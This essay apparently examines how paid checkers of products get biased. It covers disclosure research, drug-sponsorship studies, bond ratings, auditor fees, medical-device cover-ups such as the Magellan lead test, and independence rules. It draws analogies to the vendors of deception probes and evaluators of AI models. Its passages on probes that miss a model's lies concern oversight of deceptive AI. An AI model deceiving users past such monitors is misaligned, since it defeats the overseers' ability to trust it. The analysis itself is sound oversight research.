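Interpretability also involves a lot of the kind of judgement that let bias in. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature that activates when a model writes dialogue for a con man and also when it misleads a user. Someone working for the model's developer might label it "role-play", and someone whose employer sells monitors might label it "deception", both in good faith. The courtroom comparison is imperfect, because trial experts know which answer their client wants, while some AI developers sincerely want to hear about faults before release. But an assessor who spends months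 inside a company has far more contact with the client than Murrie's experts, who had only 15 minutes.

Asking experts to think harder doesn't seem to help much. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants had to list competing hypotheses in a table and score the evidence against each, which made no significant difference. Two simpler techniques failed in earlier work they review. Withholding information that could bias the expert probably works better, for example by having people label features without knowing whose model they came from. This is feasible for a batch of features, but not for an assessor who works in the developer's office.

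### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure is the usual response to a conflict of interest, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts includes it. It is easy and lets everyone carry on as before. It is meant to make readers trust a conflicted expert less, so that they end up with about the right belief.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest generally don't discount the advice enough. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased. Advisers feel morally free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and they have a strategic reason to do so because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

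Suppose a probe catches 60% of a model's lies, and its seller would normally claim 70% but claims 80% after disclosing its financial interest. A reader who subtracts five points believes 75%, which is further from the truth than the 70% they would have believed with no disclosure and no discount. With these invented numbers, a discount of 20 points would have given the reader the correct figure, but readers rarely have any basis for choosing between a discount of five points and one of 20.

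Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, returned to the question and tested both reasons for exaggerating, while trying to explain more broadly when disclosure backfires. Other experimenters have found smaller harms, or none, after adding features of real markets such as feedback and penalties for dishonesty. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are unconvinced by these favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own finding, but the argument is good, because readers can dismiss what they know is a lie but have much less idea how to adjust for a sincere researcher whose employer has a stake in the answer.

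In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers had a reason to talk up one particular jar, but they also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But those clients were the people receiving the advice, whereas an AI evaluator's client is usually the developer, not the public that relies on the report. Competition among AI evaluators could therefore easily make their reports more biased.

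Disclosing a conflict of interest is more useful to someone who can check the work. A researcher who learns that Anthropic holds shares in Goodfire doesn't have to guess how much to discount Goodfire's results on an open model, because she can download the model and repeat the analysis. For results on a closed model, she has to guess, as the listeners in Cain's experiment did. She also learns nothing from the disclosure about results that the organisation decided not to publish.

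### Drug and device studies

A seller that tests its own interpretability tool is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug, an arrangement medical researchers have studied for decades. The largest synthesis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It collected papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways. There were 75 such papers, according to WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a digest for family doctors.

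Studies sponsored by the manufacturer had more favourable results and conclusions. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, put the difference at about 30% in the Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 65 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The 30% compares how often studies favoured a product, not how large a benefit they reported. WONCA notes that 19 papers examined the size of the benefit, but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine.

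Nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random, so sponsorship may not have caused all of the difference. A company could sensibly fund only trials of products it expects to work, and those trials would come out well even if everyone involved acted honestly.

The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of independent studies did, by a ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If 90 out of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their data, about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones would. This difference is harder to explain by sponsors choosing better drugs to test, since that gives authors no reason to misdescribe their results. However, the estimate rests on only six papers, and the interval comes close to 1, which would mean no difference.

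Lundh and colleagues also concluded that standard checks for bias can't account for the pattern. Those checks cover how a team ran its trial, such as whether it allocated patients properly. A sponsor can pass all of them and still get a favorable result by choosing a convenient question, such as whether the new drug beats a weak rival, or by publishing selectively. Similarly, a company selling a probe could run a careful, reproducible comparison with a bad alternative, and a reviewer who examined only the code and the statistics would find nothing wrong.

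The bias could be larger in interpretability than in medicine, because medical researchers agree on many of the outcomes they measure, while a seller of probes can often choose its own. It could also be smaller, because outsiders can rerun an experiment on an open model, which they can't do with a drug trial. Nobody can repeat Cochrane's count for interpretability yet, because that would require many sponsored and independent tests of similar tools. The table of results in a seller's paper is probably more trustworthy than the abstract.

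### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Drug studies compare different products with different sponsors. The American bond market provided a cleaner test, in which the product was the same and only the payer differed. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard and Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

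Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Moody's ratings were higher before Standard and Poor's began charging issuers. Afterwards, Standard and Poor's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

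The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. In the published version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues add that ratings rose only where the conflict was greater, for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. This pattern is roughly what the ratings models predict, and it would be unlikely if Standard and Poor's had simply become more generous.

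Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. Standard and Poor's may have been too harsh when investors paid, or issuers' fees may have allowed it to do better research. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports the second explanation. It reports that after agencies started charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid.

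That objection is serious, but it seems to apply less to a later change in incentives. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers than Standard and Poor's after Moody's went public, again especially for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. Commercial pressure probably did raise ratings, but the fees may also have paid for better analysis. The same could be true of a company whose tool sales pay for computing power that a nonprofit couldn't afford.

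Economists could have this argument only because they could check which bonds defaulted. If evaluators started giving models better safety grades after a change in who paid them, there would be no comparable record to check the grades against. Researchers could still use the first half of the method by having two evaluators with different funding examine the same model at the same time. A persistent gap between their grades would show that something other than the model was affecting them, but not which evaluator's grades were correct.

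### Auditors' consulting fees

The best-known null result comes from accounting. When an auditor doubts that a company will survive the coming year, it adds a going-concern warning to its report. Company managers want to avoid these warnings, and many audit firms were also selling consulting to the companies they audited, so critics suspected that the consulting income made auditors less willing to issue them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the likelihood of a warning and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. Geiger and Rama (2003), in *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, also found no link between consulting fees and warnings among manufacturers in financial trouble.

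DeFond and colleagues think that auditors had too much to lose. That fits the reputation models, since exposure was likely and costly. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, the failure is public, the report carries the auditor's name, and investors can sue. Gujarat's auditors also faced severe penalties in principle, but they reported to a regulator that barely used their reports. The two findings are therefore compatible, since paid checkers misreport a lot when they are unlikely to be caught and much less when they are likely to be.

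But the null result doesn't show that it is harmless for clients to pay their checkers. Every company in such a study pays its own auditor, so the study can only compare clients that pay more with clients that pay less. If the arrangement made all auditors a little too lenient, the study wouldn't detect it. The researchers in Gujarat compared auditors who were paid by the plants with auditors who weren't, which is a much bigger change.

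A going-concern warning is also a crude measure, because an auditor either issues one or doesn't. Suppose auditors warn 40% of troubled clients that buy little consulting and 36% of those that buy a lot. With 500 companies in each group, the expected gap of four points is about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers normally require a gap of about twice the standard error. Most studies of that size would find no significant difference, even if auditors had failed to warn one in ten of the heavy consulting clients they should have warned.

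Later work has weakened the earlier finding that consulting fees had no effect. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non-audit fees and audit quality*, grouped the data to reduce measurement error and found that higher consulting fees did reduce going-concern warnings around 2002, when Congress restricted auditors' consulting. The trends afterwards were consistent with better audits. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied Australian companies and also found fewer warnings where consulting fees were higher, but the auditors' decisions were more accurate. An auditor who also consults for a company may know it better. That is a fair argument for letting toolmakers assess models they have worked on, provided someone can later check which assessments were right.

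Companies can also influence an audit's outcome by changing auditors, a form of ratings shopping that comparing fees may miss. The American Accounting Association has described research on many distressed US firms, most of which shopped for a favourable opinion. This shopping made a going-concern warning less likely and financial misstatements more common.

Interpretability lacks most of what kept the auditors careful. A company that runs out of money can't hide it for long, but a model might deceive its users for years. A seller whose contract disclaims accuracy also has less to fear from a lawsuit. The small number of evaluators may help, since each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give checkers better incentives, but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets can't keep reporting reliable without regulatory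 oversight.

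## Medical products whose faults came out late or through outsiders

Prosecutors and inspectors have published internal emails and test reports from cases involving faulty medical products. These records make it possible to trace how bad news stayed inside a company, including who knew about a fault, who could have acted on it, and what finally forced the company to admit it. Statistics on auditors and rating agencies measure the average bias of paid checkers but lack this detail. The medical cases are public only because something went badly wrong, so nobody can use them to estimate how often companies hide faults.

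### A lead test that read too low

Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company, made the LeadCare devices, which measure lead in blood. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain, and symptoms usually appear only at dangerous levels, so doctors depend on blood tests. From 2012, US health authorities recommended follow-up at 5 micrograms per decilitre, including a search of the home for the source of the lead. If the test reads too low, nobody looks for the source. A deception probe that misses a lie likewise gives its user false reassurance about something the user can't see.

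In 2024 prosecutors suspended fraud charges against Magellan under the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which the company accepted the following account. In late 2012 Magellan asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, to clear LeadCare Ultra, a new model for hospital laboratories. The FDA asked for tests at different temperatures and humidities. On June 27, 2013, an employee running them found that blood gave low readings when measured soon after mixing with the product's chemical solution, while the same samples gave acceptable readings after a day or two. The director of quality assurance emailed colleagues under the subject line "HELP". The chief executive and chief operating officer knew by the next day.

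Magellan didn't send the FDA those results. In July it submitted a different study, which checked the device's voltages and currents but didn't measure lead. The FDA cleared the device in August. The accuracy figures on the label came from laboratories that were free to let samples stand before measuring them, which could easily have hidden the fault. Magellan's scientists reproduced the fault repeatedly that autumn. They noted in one report that adding a waiting time to the instructions would mean sending new data to the FDA. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), some results from a September study missed the pass mark, and the final report recommended widening it. Magellan began selling the Ultra in December.

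The same fault affected LeadCare II, a device for doctors' offices that performed more than half of US lead tests and earned most of Magellan's revenue. In November 2013 the company ran 23 blood samples through both systems and got the same results, but it didn't then measure how badly LeadCare II was affected. In spring 2015, by Magellan's admission, the chief executive told a manager to leave LeadCare II out of a study so that the company could maintain "plausible deniability". Executives had also ordered that a study of a third model not measure samples immediately after mixing, because they expected it to fail. By choosing what to test in this way, a company can avoid producing adverse findings that it would then have to hide.

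Customers found the fault independently. On August 13, 2014, a Baltimore hospital and a Washington laboratory complained that samples read low at first and higher an hour later. "This is what we were afraid of," the quality director wrote to colleagues, but she told one of the customers that Magellan had been unable to reproduce such large differences. In November the company advised Ultra users to wait 24 hours before measuring, but it still didn't tell the FDA. Magellan called the fault infrequent, although in its largest study the fault had appeared in every sample measured straight after mixing.

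In March 2015 Magellan hired an outside statistician to review that study. He calculated that immediate readings were on average 53% below the reference value. At that rate, a child with a true level of 9 would get a result of about 4.2, which counted as normal. A child with a level of 60, high enough for doctors to consider hospital treatment, would get about 28. The statistician repeatedly urged Magellan to report the fault and finally said, "If you do not tell the FDA, I will." Magellan filed a report on April 2 that gave a misleading account of when it had found the problem, and the FDA didn't reply.

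Magellan was paying the statistician, so being paid by the client doesn't always silence a checker. But his threat worked because he could report the finding to a regulator that had a legal right to it and could stop sales. Someone who found a similar fault in a deception probe might have no comparable regulator to report it to.

Magellan's owners, a group of venture capital firms, were then trying to sell the company. Meridian Bioscience bought it in March 2016 for $66 million, over $15 million more than the next highest offer. Magellan had told Meridian about part of the Ultra problem, but not that its best-selling product, LeadCare II, had the same fault. Magellan's chief executive later received a bonus of about $2 million. Magellan warned some LeadCare II customers eight months after the sale. It mailed the accompanying report to the FDA, which required electronic filing and didn't receive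 the report until 2017.

The FDA began asking urgent questions only after Magellan applied, in March 2017, to replace the 24-hour wait with a shorter procedure. By May it had concluded that LeadCare devices could not accurately test blood drawn from a vein, however long the user waited. Hospitals had therefore relied for more than two years on a workaround that didn't fix the problem. The FDA's warning did not cover fingerstick samples, which most LeadCare II users took, so it did not apply to most of the country's lead tests. Even so, health authorities estimated that tens of thousands of people had received false results. One state managed to identify the patients whose venous blood had been tested on the devices, but only 18% of those who qualified for a retest got one.

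Magellan agreed to pay $42 million in fines, forfeiture and compensation, according to the Justice Department's *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*. The three executives pleaded guilty in March 2025 and received between six months and a year of home detention, according to the Justice Department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced* (2025). Manganis (2025), in *Feds, Ex-Magellan CEO Still Split Over Sentencing Factors*, reported that the chief executive admitted to selling misbranded devices and that her lawyers objected that prosecutors were trying to bring in allegations "never put to proof". The agreed facts are therefore those the company admitted, and no jury has ruled on what each executive intended.

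### Defibrillators that failed without warning

Guidant's engineers also knew about a fault for years, but the company had a better argument for keeping quiet. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it when its rhythm becomes deadly. Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR could short-circuit while doing so, leaving the patient unprotected. The company changed the manufacturing process in April 2002, decided that this wasn't enough, and introduced a corrected version in November.

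Guidant kept selling uncorrected devices. Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues (2006), in *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation*, found that doctors continued to implant about 4,000 of them from existing stock, including 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own inventory. Guidant did not tell doctors or patients about the fault, reasoning that surgery to replace a device was riskier than leaving it in. By 2005 it knew of 28 short circuits among 26,000 devices, or roughly one in 930. This was a serious argument for patients who already had the device, but it doesn't apply to devices that had not yet been implanted.

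In August 2003, according to the charges in the Justice Department's *US v. Guidant LLC*, Guidant told the FDA that its design changes to a device hadn't affected safety or effectiveness. It found a similar fault in another product line in early 2004. After a patient in Spain died that July, it sent doctors a "Product Update" without telling the FDA that it was a safety correction. Guidant later admitted both the false statement and the failure to notify, according to the department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty*.

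Guidant learned of another failure on March 4, 2005, according to The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (2005). Ten days later Joshua Oukrop, a college student with a Prizm 2, died of cardiac arrest. His doctors found similar short circuits in the FDA's database of adverse events, HealthDay reported, and 47 of their other patients had the same model. In late May The New York Times revealed that Guidant had kept the flaw from doctors, and the FDA then opened its inquiry. Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices on June 17 (Meier, 2005, *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices*).

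The FDA could have acted sooner. Guidant had sent it a report in February that separated out the short circuits, but a senior FDA official later said he wasn't familiar with it. Doctors would have read such reports closely, but they couldn't get them. The FDA refused the newspaper's request for Guidant's annual reports on the device, saying failure data were a trade secret (Meier, 2005, *F.D.A. Will Not Release Some Data on Heart Devices*).

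Guidant commissioned the Myerburg panel after the scandal broke and promised it free access to documents and staff. The panel was still quite critical of how the company handled faults after detecting them. It found that the company's monitoring had detected the fault, and that FDA inspectors had never objected to the monitoring system. But engineers judged how serious a failure was, usually with little input from doctors, and company policy was to disclose problems when a device performed worse than its design predicted. A rare fault could kill people and still fall within the predicted failure rate. Many employees, including senior managers, regularly received a summary of fault trends known as the Red Book, but it was unclear what they were supposed to do with it. The panel suspected that this wide circulation reassured people, because so many had seen the figures and nobody was raising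 concerns.

Exposure was expensive for Guidant. Its US sales of pacemakers and defibrillators in the third quarter of 2005 were 29% lower than a year earlier, and a court imposed about $296 million in fines and forfeiture in 2011. Under economic models of reputation, losses this large would keep a company honest if it thought exposure likely. Guidant may not have thought so, since its devices would fail inside people with serious heart conditions. The panel noted that doctors often learn of a patient's death only after the burial, when the device can no longer be retrieved.

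### Philips's foam and PIP's silicone

Philips Respironics recalled millions of sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in June 2021 because their sound-dampening foam could break down and release particles and gases that users might inhale. FDA inspectors who visited its Pennsylvania plant later that year found that the company had known about the problem since at least 2015 but had opened no formal corrective process until 2019. In 2023 ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that Philips had held back thousands of complaints before the recall. The amount of harm remains disputed. Philips said its later tests found serious injury unlikely, while the FDA considered the testing inadequate. A company can delay disclosure for years without knowing how dangerous a fault is, and it may treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

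From about 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) fraudulently filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European rules required an outside body to certify its quality system, and PIP hired and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do so. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the purchase records before the auditors arrived. The fraud came out in March 2010, when the French regulator inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

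PIP paid its certifier, TÜV, which did not catch the fault, but the scope of TÜV's checks may have mattered more than the payment. TÜV has maintained that PIP deceived it, and French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was negligent. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the implants, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. An honest certifier paid from a public fund could also have missed the silicone if it checked only the paperwork it was shown. The engineers in Gujarat caught false pollution readings because they arrived unannounced and took their own measurements. For an AI model, the equivalent would be an evaluator who runs new tests on the released version instead of reviewing the developer's description of its tests.

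### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. An outside test produced different results from Epic's own figures. Nobody has shown that Epic hid anything, and the gap could have come from ordinary choices about how to measure success.

A model that predicts disease is usually judged by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a value of 0.63. At the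 alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so a busy doctor would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

Part of the difference probably came from the definition of sepsis. Wong's team used clinical criteria for when sepsis began, while Epic's developers had used billing records and the timing of doctors' interventions. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its correct predictions could have been for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. A deception probe could score well for a similar reason if its test set included many answers with explicit admissions of lying, since anyone reading the text would have caught the same lies.

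Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. The study did come from a single health system, and accuracy could well differ elsewhere. But Epic responded fairly quickly to the published criticism. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model, changing the definition of when sepsis starts, reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

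The Michigan researchers could do this because their hospital was a customer. They had the model's scores, the patients' records and the freedom to publish. Oukrop's doctors had only a public database of incomplete reports. A customer of an interpretability company could be in the Michigan researchers' position, but only if its contract allows publication and it knows, independently of the company's tool, which of the model's answers were deceptive.

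### How the bad news got stuck

Complaints often reached staff who could answer customers but had no power to halt a product. Magellan's support staff logged some reports of inconsistent readings as help-desk requests, and the quality director told FDA inspectors that the company hadn't worked out how to turn such a request into a formal complaint in its software. At Guidant, complaints first reached a technical group that included engineers and a few nurses but no doctors. An engineer at an AI company who finds that a purchased probe missed an obvious lie will probably write to the seller's support desk too. Unless support staff can pass the report to someone with the power to withdraw the probe, the seller may fix the problem for that customer but not for the others.

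The companies' own hazard classifications made it easier for them to tolerate faults. Magellan's list of hazards for the Ultra did not include falsely low results, even after its studies had found them. Its list for LeadCare II did include a false negative, but rated the harm as minor and reversible, although lead poisoning can cause lifelong brain damage. Sellers of AI monitors will have to make similar judgements. Missing a lie may deserve a low rating if the monitor is watching a customer-service chatbot, but would be far more serious if it is watching an agent that runs a company's servers.

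Quiet fixes caused a different problem. Guidant improved its device but kept selling the old version, and Magellan changed its instructions without the clearance it needed. A company that hosts its tool online can replace the old version for everybody at once, with no leftover stock, but it can't undo decisions people made using that version. If a developer released a model partly because a probe found no deception, and the seller later discovers that the probe was faulty, the developer has to rerun the test. It will do so only if the seller admits that the earlier results were unreliable. A release note about "improved accuracy" would not make that clear.

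These failures are easier to see in hindsight. Magellan's fault didn't appear in every experiment, and a low rate of failure like Guidant's can look like chance for a long time. A recall can also mean that a company's quality system is working. Suppose two sellers each have ten serious faults in their probes. One looks hard, finds nine and announces them all, while the other finds two and announces both. The first seller's product is safer, though its public record is worse. Anyone who chose between them by counting published failures would pick the second seller, and would give both a reason to stop looking.

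## Rules that separate quality control from development

At Magellan and Guidant, employees who knew about a fault did not stop the product. Regulators in several industries try to prevent this by giving the people who check a product some independence from those who make or sell it. Their rules differ widely, and in 2026 American regulators relaxed parts of two of them.

### Who can reject a product

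Section 211.22 of the US federal drug regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves procedures and specifications, and reviews production records for errors. If a contractor makes the drug, the company's own quality unit still decides whether to accept it.

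A production manager can't ship a batch of tablets until the quality unit has reviewed its records and test results, even if the manager thinks the batch is fine. If the supplier of the probe that detects made-up citations had such a unit, the unit could refuse to release a version that missed fabrications about famous cases, even if the sales team had promised that version to the law firm.

The rule doesn't specify whom the unit reports to. In non-binding guidance from 2006, the FDA wrote that it normally expects the quality unit to be independent of development and manufacturing. The agency accepts that one person may occasionally have to do both production and quality work, and recommends that another qualified person periodically review the quality work in that case. Many sellers of interpretability tools are so small that they would want the same exception.

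A company can also have a quality unit that doesn't do its job. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*, relayed figures from Simone Pitts, an FDA investigator. In the 2024 fiscal year, inspectors' two most common findings at drug companies were failure to follow the quality unit's written procedures, cited 184 times, and failure to investigate discrepancies, cited 116 times. Pitts also said that staff are on their best behaviour when investigators arrive but later forget and return to their normal routines, so investigators stay and watch. These counts don't show what share of companies broke the rules, but they suggest that somebody outside the company needs to check that the quality unit uses its legal power to reject.

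The rules for medical devices are looser. On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality rule with an international standard. The old rule required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The FDA acknowledged that the new rule does not explicitly require this, but argued that companies need flexibility in assigning staff and that those with successful quality systems will take a similar approach anyway.

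The same change lets inspectors read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). The agency had previously not reviewed internal audits during routine inspections of any company it regulates, because it wanted those audits to be "candid and meaningful" (FDA, 2007). It could still obtain them in litigation and some other cases. When the FDA proposed giving inspectors this access, Dennis Gucciardo, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s QMSR* (2022), predicted a "chilling effect". The agency replied that companies already show these records to other regulators, and that its inspectors could already see the underlying complaints and corrective actions.

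Gucciardo's worry is reasonable. An engineer who expects an inspector to read her report may write that a probe "has room for improvement" when she means that it misses half of a model's lies. But an audit that no outsider can read is easy to ignore, as Guidant's widely circulated fault summaries were. Early inspections can't settle the argument, because if companies had started writing blander audits, inspectors would have found less in them. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reported that the most common findings between February and mid-April 2026 concerned risk management, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling.

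### Independence from cost and schedule

Nuclear regulators focus on the pressures that might sway people who check safety-related work. Criterion I of Appendix B, the quality assurance rule for US nuclear plants, says these people must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out, as quoted in slides posted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2009). They must also report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

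This rule lets an operator choose its own structure, but it is hard to apply at the top, where one chief executive answers for both safety and the schedule. In a start-up, the problem begins almost immediately. A head of testing who reports directly to a founder about to raise money is still under pressure, despite having the shortest possible reporting line.

Until recently, banks had a more specific standard for the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. A flawed model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the people who validated a model were generally supposed to be people who were not responsible for developing or using it and did not "have a stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". Developers could do some of the validation, but an independent party had to review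 it critically and run additional checks.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the rigor of a review as more important than the bank's organisational structure. It still recommends "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get a model changed, and warns of conflicts between development and validation teams. But supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and a bank may use a model before finishing validation if the need is urgent, ideally with limits or closer monitoring.

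The agencies have a point, since an independent reviewer who doesn't understand a model is of little use. But rigor is much harder for an outsider to judge than structure. A bank examiner can check in an afternoon whom a validator reports to, but needs technical skill and more time to find out whether the validator asked the right questions. Regulators who stop looking at structure therefore need better experts of their own.

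The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to request information about how banks use these systems. A probe may still be covered because it is an ordinary statistical classifier, so a bank could have guidance on validating the probe but none on validating the language model the probe monitors. The guidance also covers products that banks buy from vendors, even when the vendor won't reveal its code or data, and mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to assess a model's design.

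### What an auditor may not sell

Auditors raise a different problem because they work for a separate firm that may want to sell the client other services. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Under the audit rules in the U.S. Code, a firm that audits a public company may not sell it eight kinds of service at the same time. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, and taking over the client's internal audit. The list reflects the principle that auditors should not check their own work or act as the client's managers. Auditors may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells investors.

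The company still pays for its audit, but its managers no longer choose the auditor or set the fee. The law gives both jobs to a committee of directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company. An audit's lead partner and reviewing partner must each step aside after five consecutive years, although the firm can stay. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

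The law also tells auditors what to do when a client refuses to act. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management doesn't fix it, the auditor must report to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the commission within another business day, even if it resigns. Investors can't sue the audit firm over what it says in that report. Magellan's statistician had to threaten, on his own initiative, to go to the company's regulator, whereas an auditor in his position would have had a legal duty to report and some legal protection.

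A similar ban for AI would stop a company from certifying a model while also selling tools to the model's developer for building or repairing it. The company could still sell tools to one developer and assess another. But there are so few leading developers that it would lose a large share of its possible tool customers each time it accepted an assessment.

### Inspectors who work on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme to every operating site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have had at least two. The inspectors walk through the plant, attend meetings and can arrive unannounced at night. They may not own shares in plant operators, and the NRC has long limited each posting to seven years so that inspectors don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

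Inspectors can miss a serious fault even in a plant they visit daily. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had corroded a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later concluded that the agency had let the plant run past a proposed inspection deadline, largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, the inspectors' independence from the operator didn't stop the operator's costs from influencing their own agency's decision.

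The largest American banks have had teams of examiners stationed on site. The OCC has rotated its lead examiners at large banks about every five years, and federal law requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving their jobs before joining a bank they supervised.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to work out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks. Supervisors told him that colleagues were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that the search for consensus slowed decisions and weakened criticism. One said they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating examiners every five years can't prevent capture that happens that quickly, and it doesn't help an examiner who worries more about offending her manager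 than about offending the bank.

Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. In excerpts that ProPublica and *This American Life* published in 2014, her colleagues discussed a transaction that troubled them and then raised it very gently with the bank. Segarra said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings cover one team at one bank, but they fit Beim's description.

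Banks can't choose their examiners, end their visits or refuse them records. This makes bank examiners different from the outside assessors that AI companies invite in, although the companies have compared the two. The NRC and the OCC fund much of their supervision by charging the firms they inspect, but those firms can't withhold the money after a bad report. The table compares these arrangements with the rules for companies' own staff and auditors.

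| Checker | Reporting line | Power to stop release | Who sets pay | Limits on other business | Rotation | Duty to report to regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug quality unit | Normally independent of production, by guidance | Can reject any batch | Manufacturer | None | None | None in this rule |
| Device design reviewers (since February 2026) | Manufacturer decides | No veto specified | Manufacturer | None | None | Manufacturer must report certain complaints |
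| Nuclear quality assurance staff | High enough to resist cost and schedule pressure | Not specified in Criterion I | Plant operator | None in Criterion I | None | None in Criterion I |
| Bank model validators (since April 2026) | Bank decides | Influence recommended, not enforceable | Bank | None | None | None in the guidance |
| Company auditors | Independent directors | Can refuse a clean opinion | Independent directors, using company money | Eight kinds of service banned | Two senior partners, after five years | Yes, if the company leaves serious illegal acts unremedied |
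| Nuclear resident inspectors | NRC | NRC can order a shutdown | NRC | No shares in plant operators | After seven years | Employed by the regulator |
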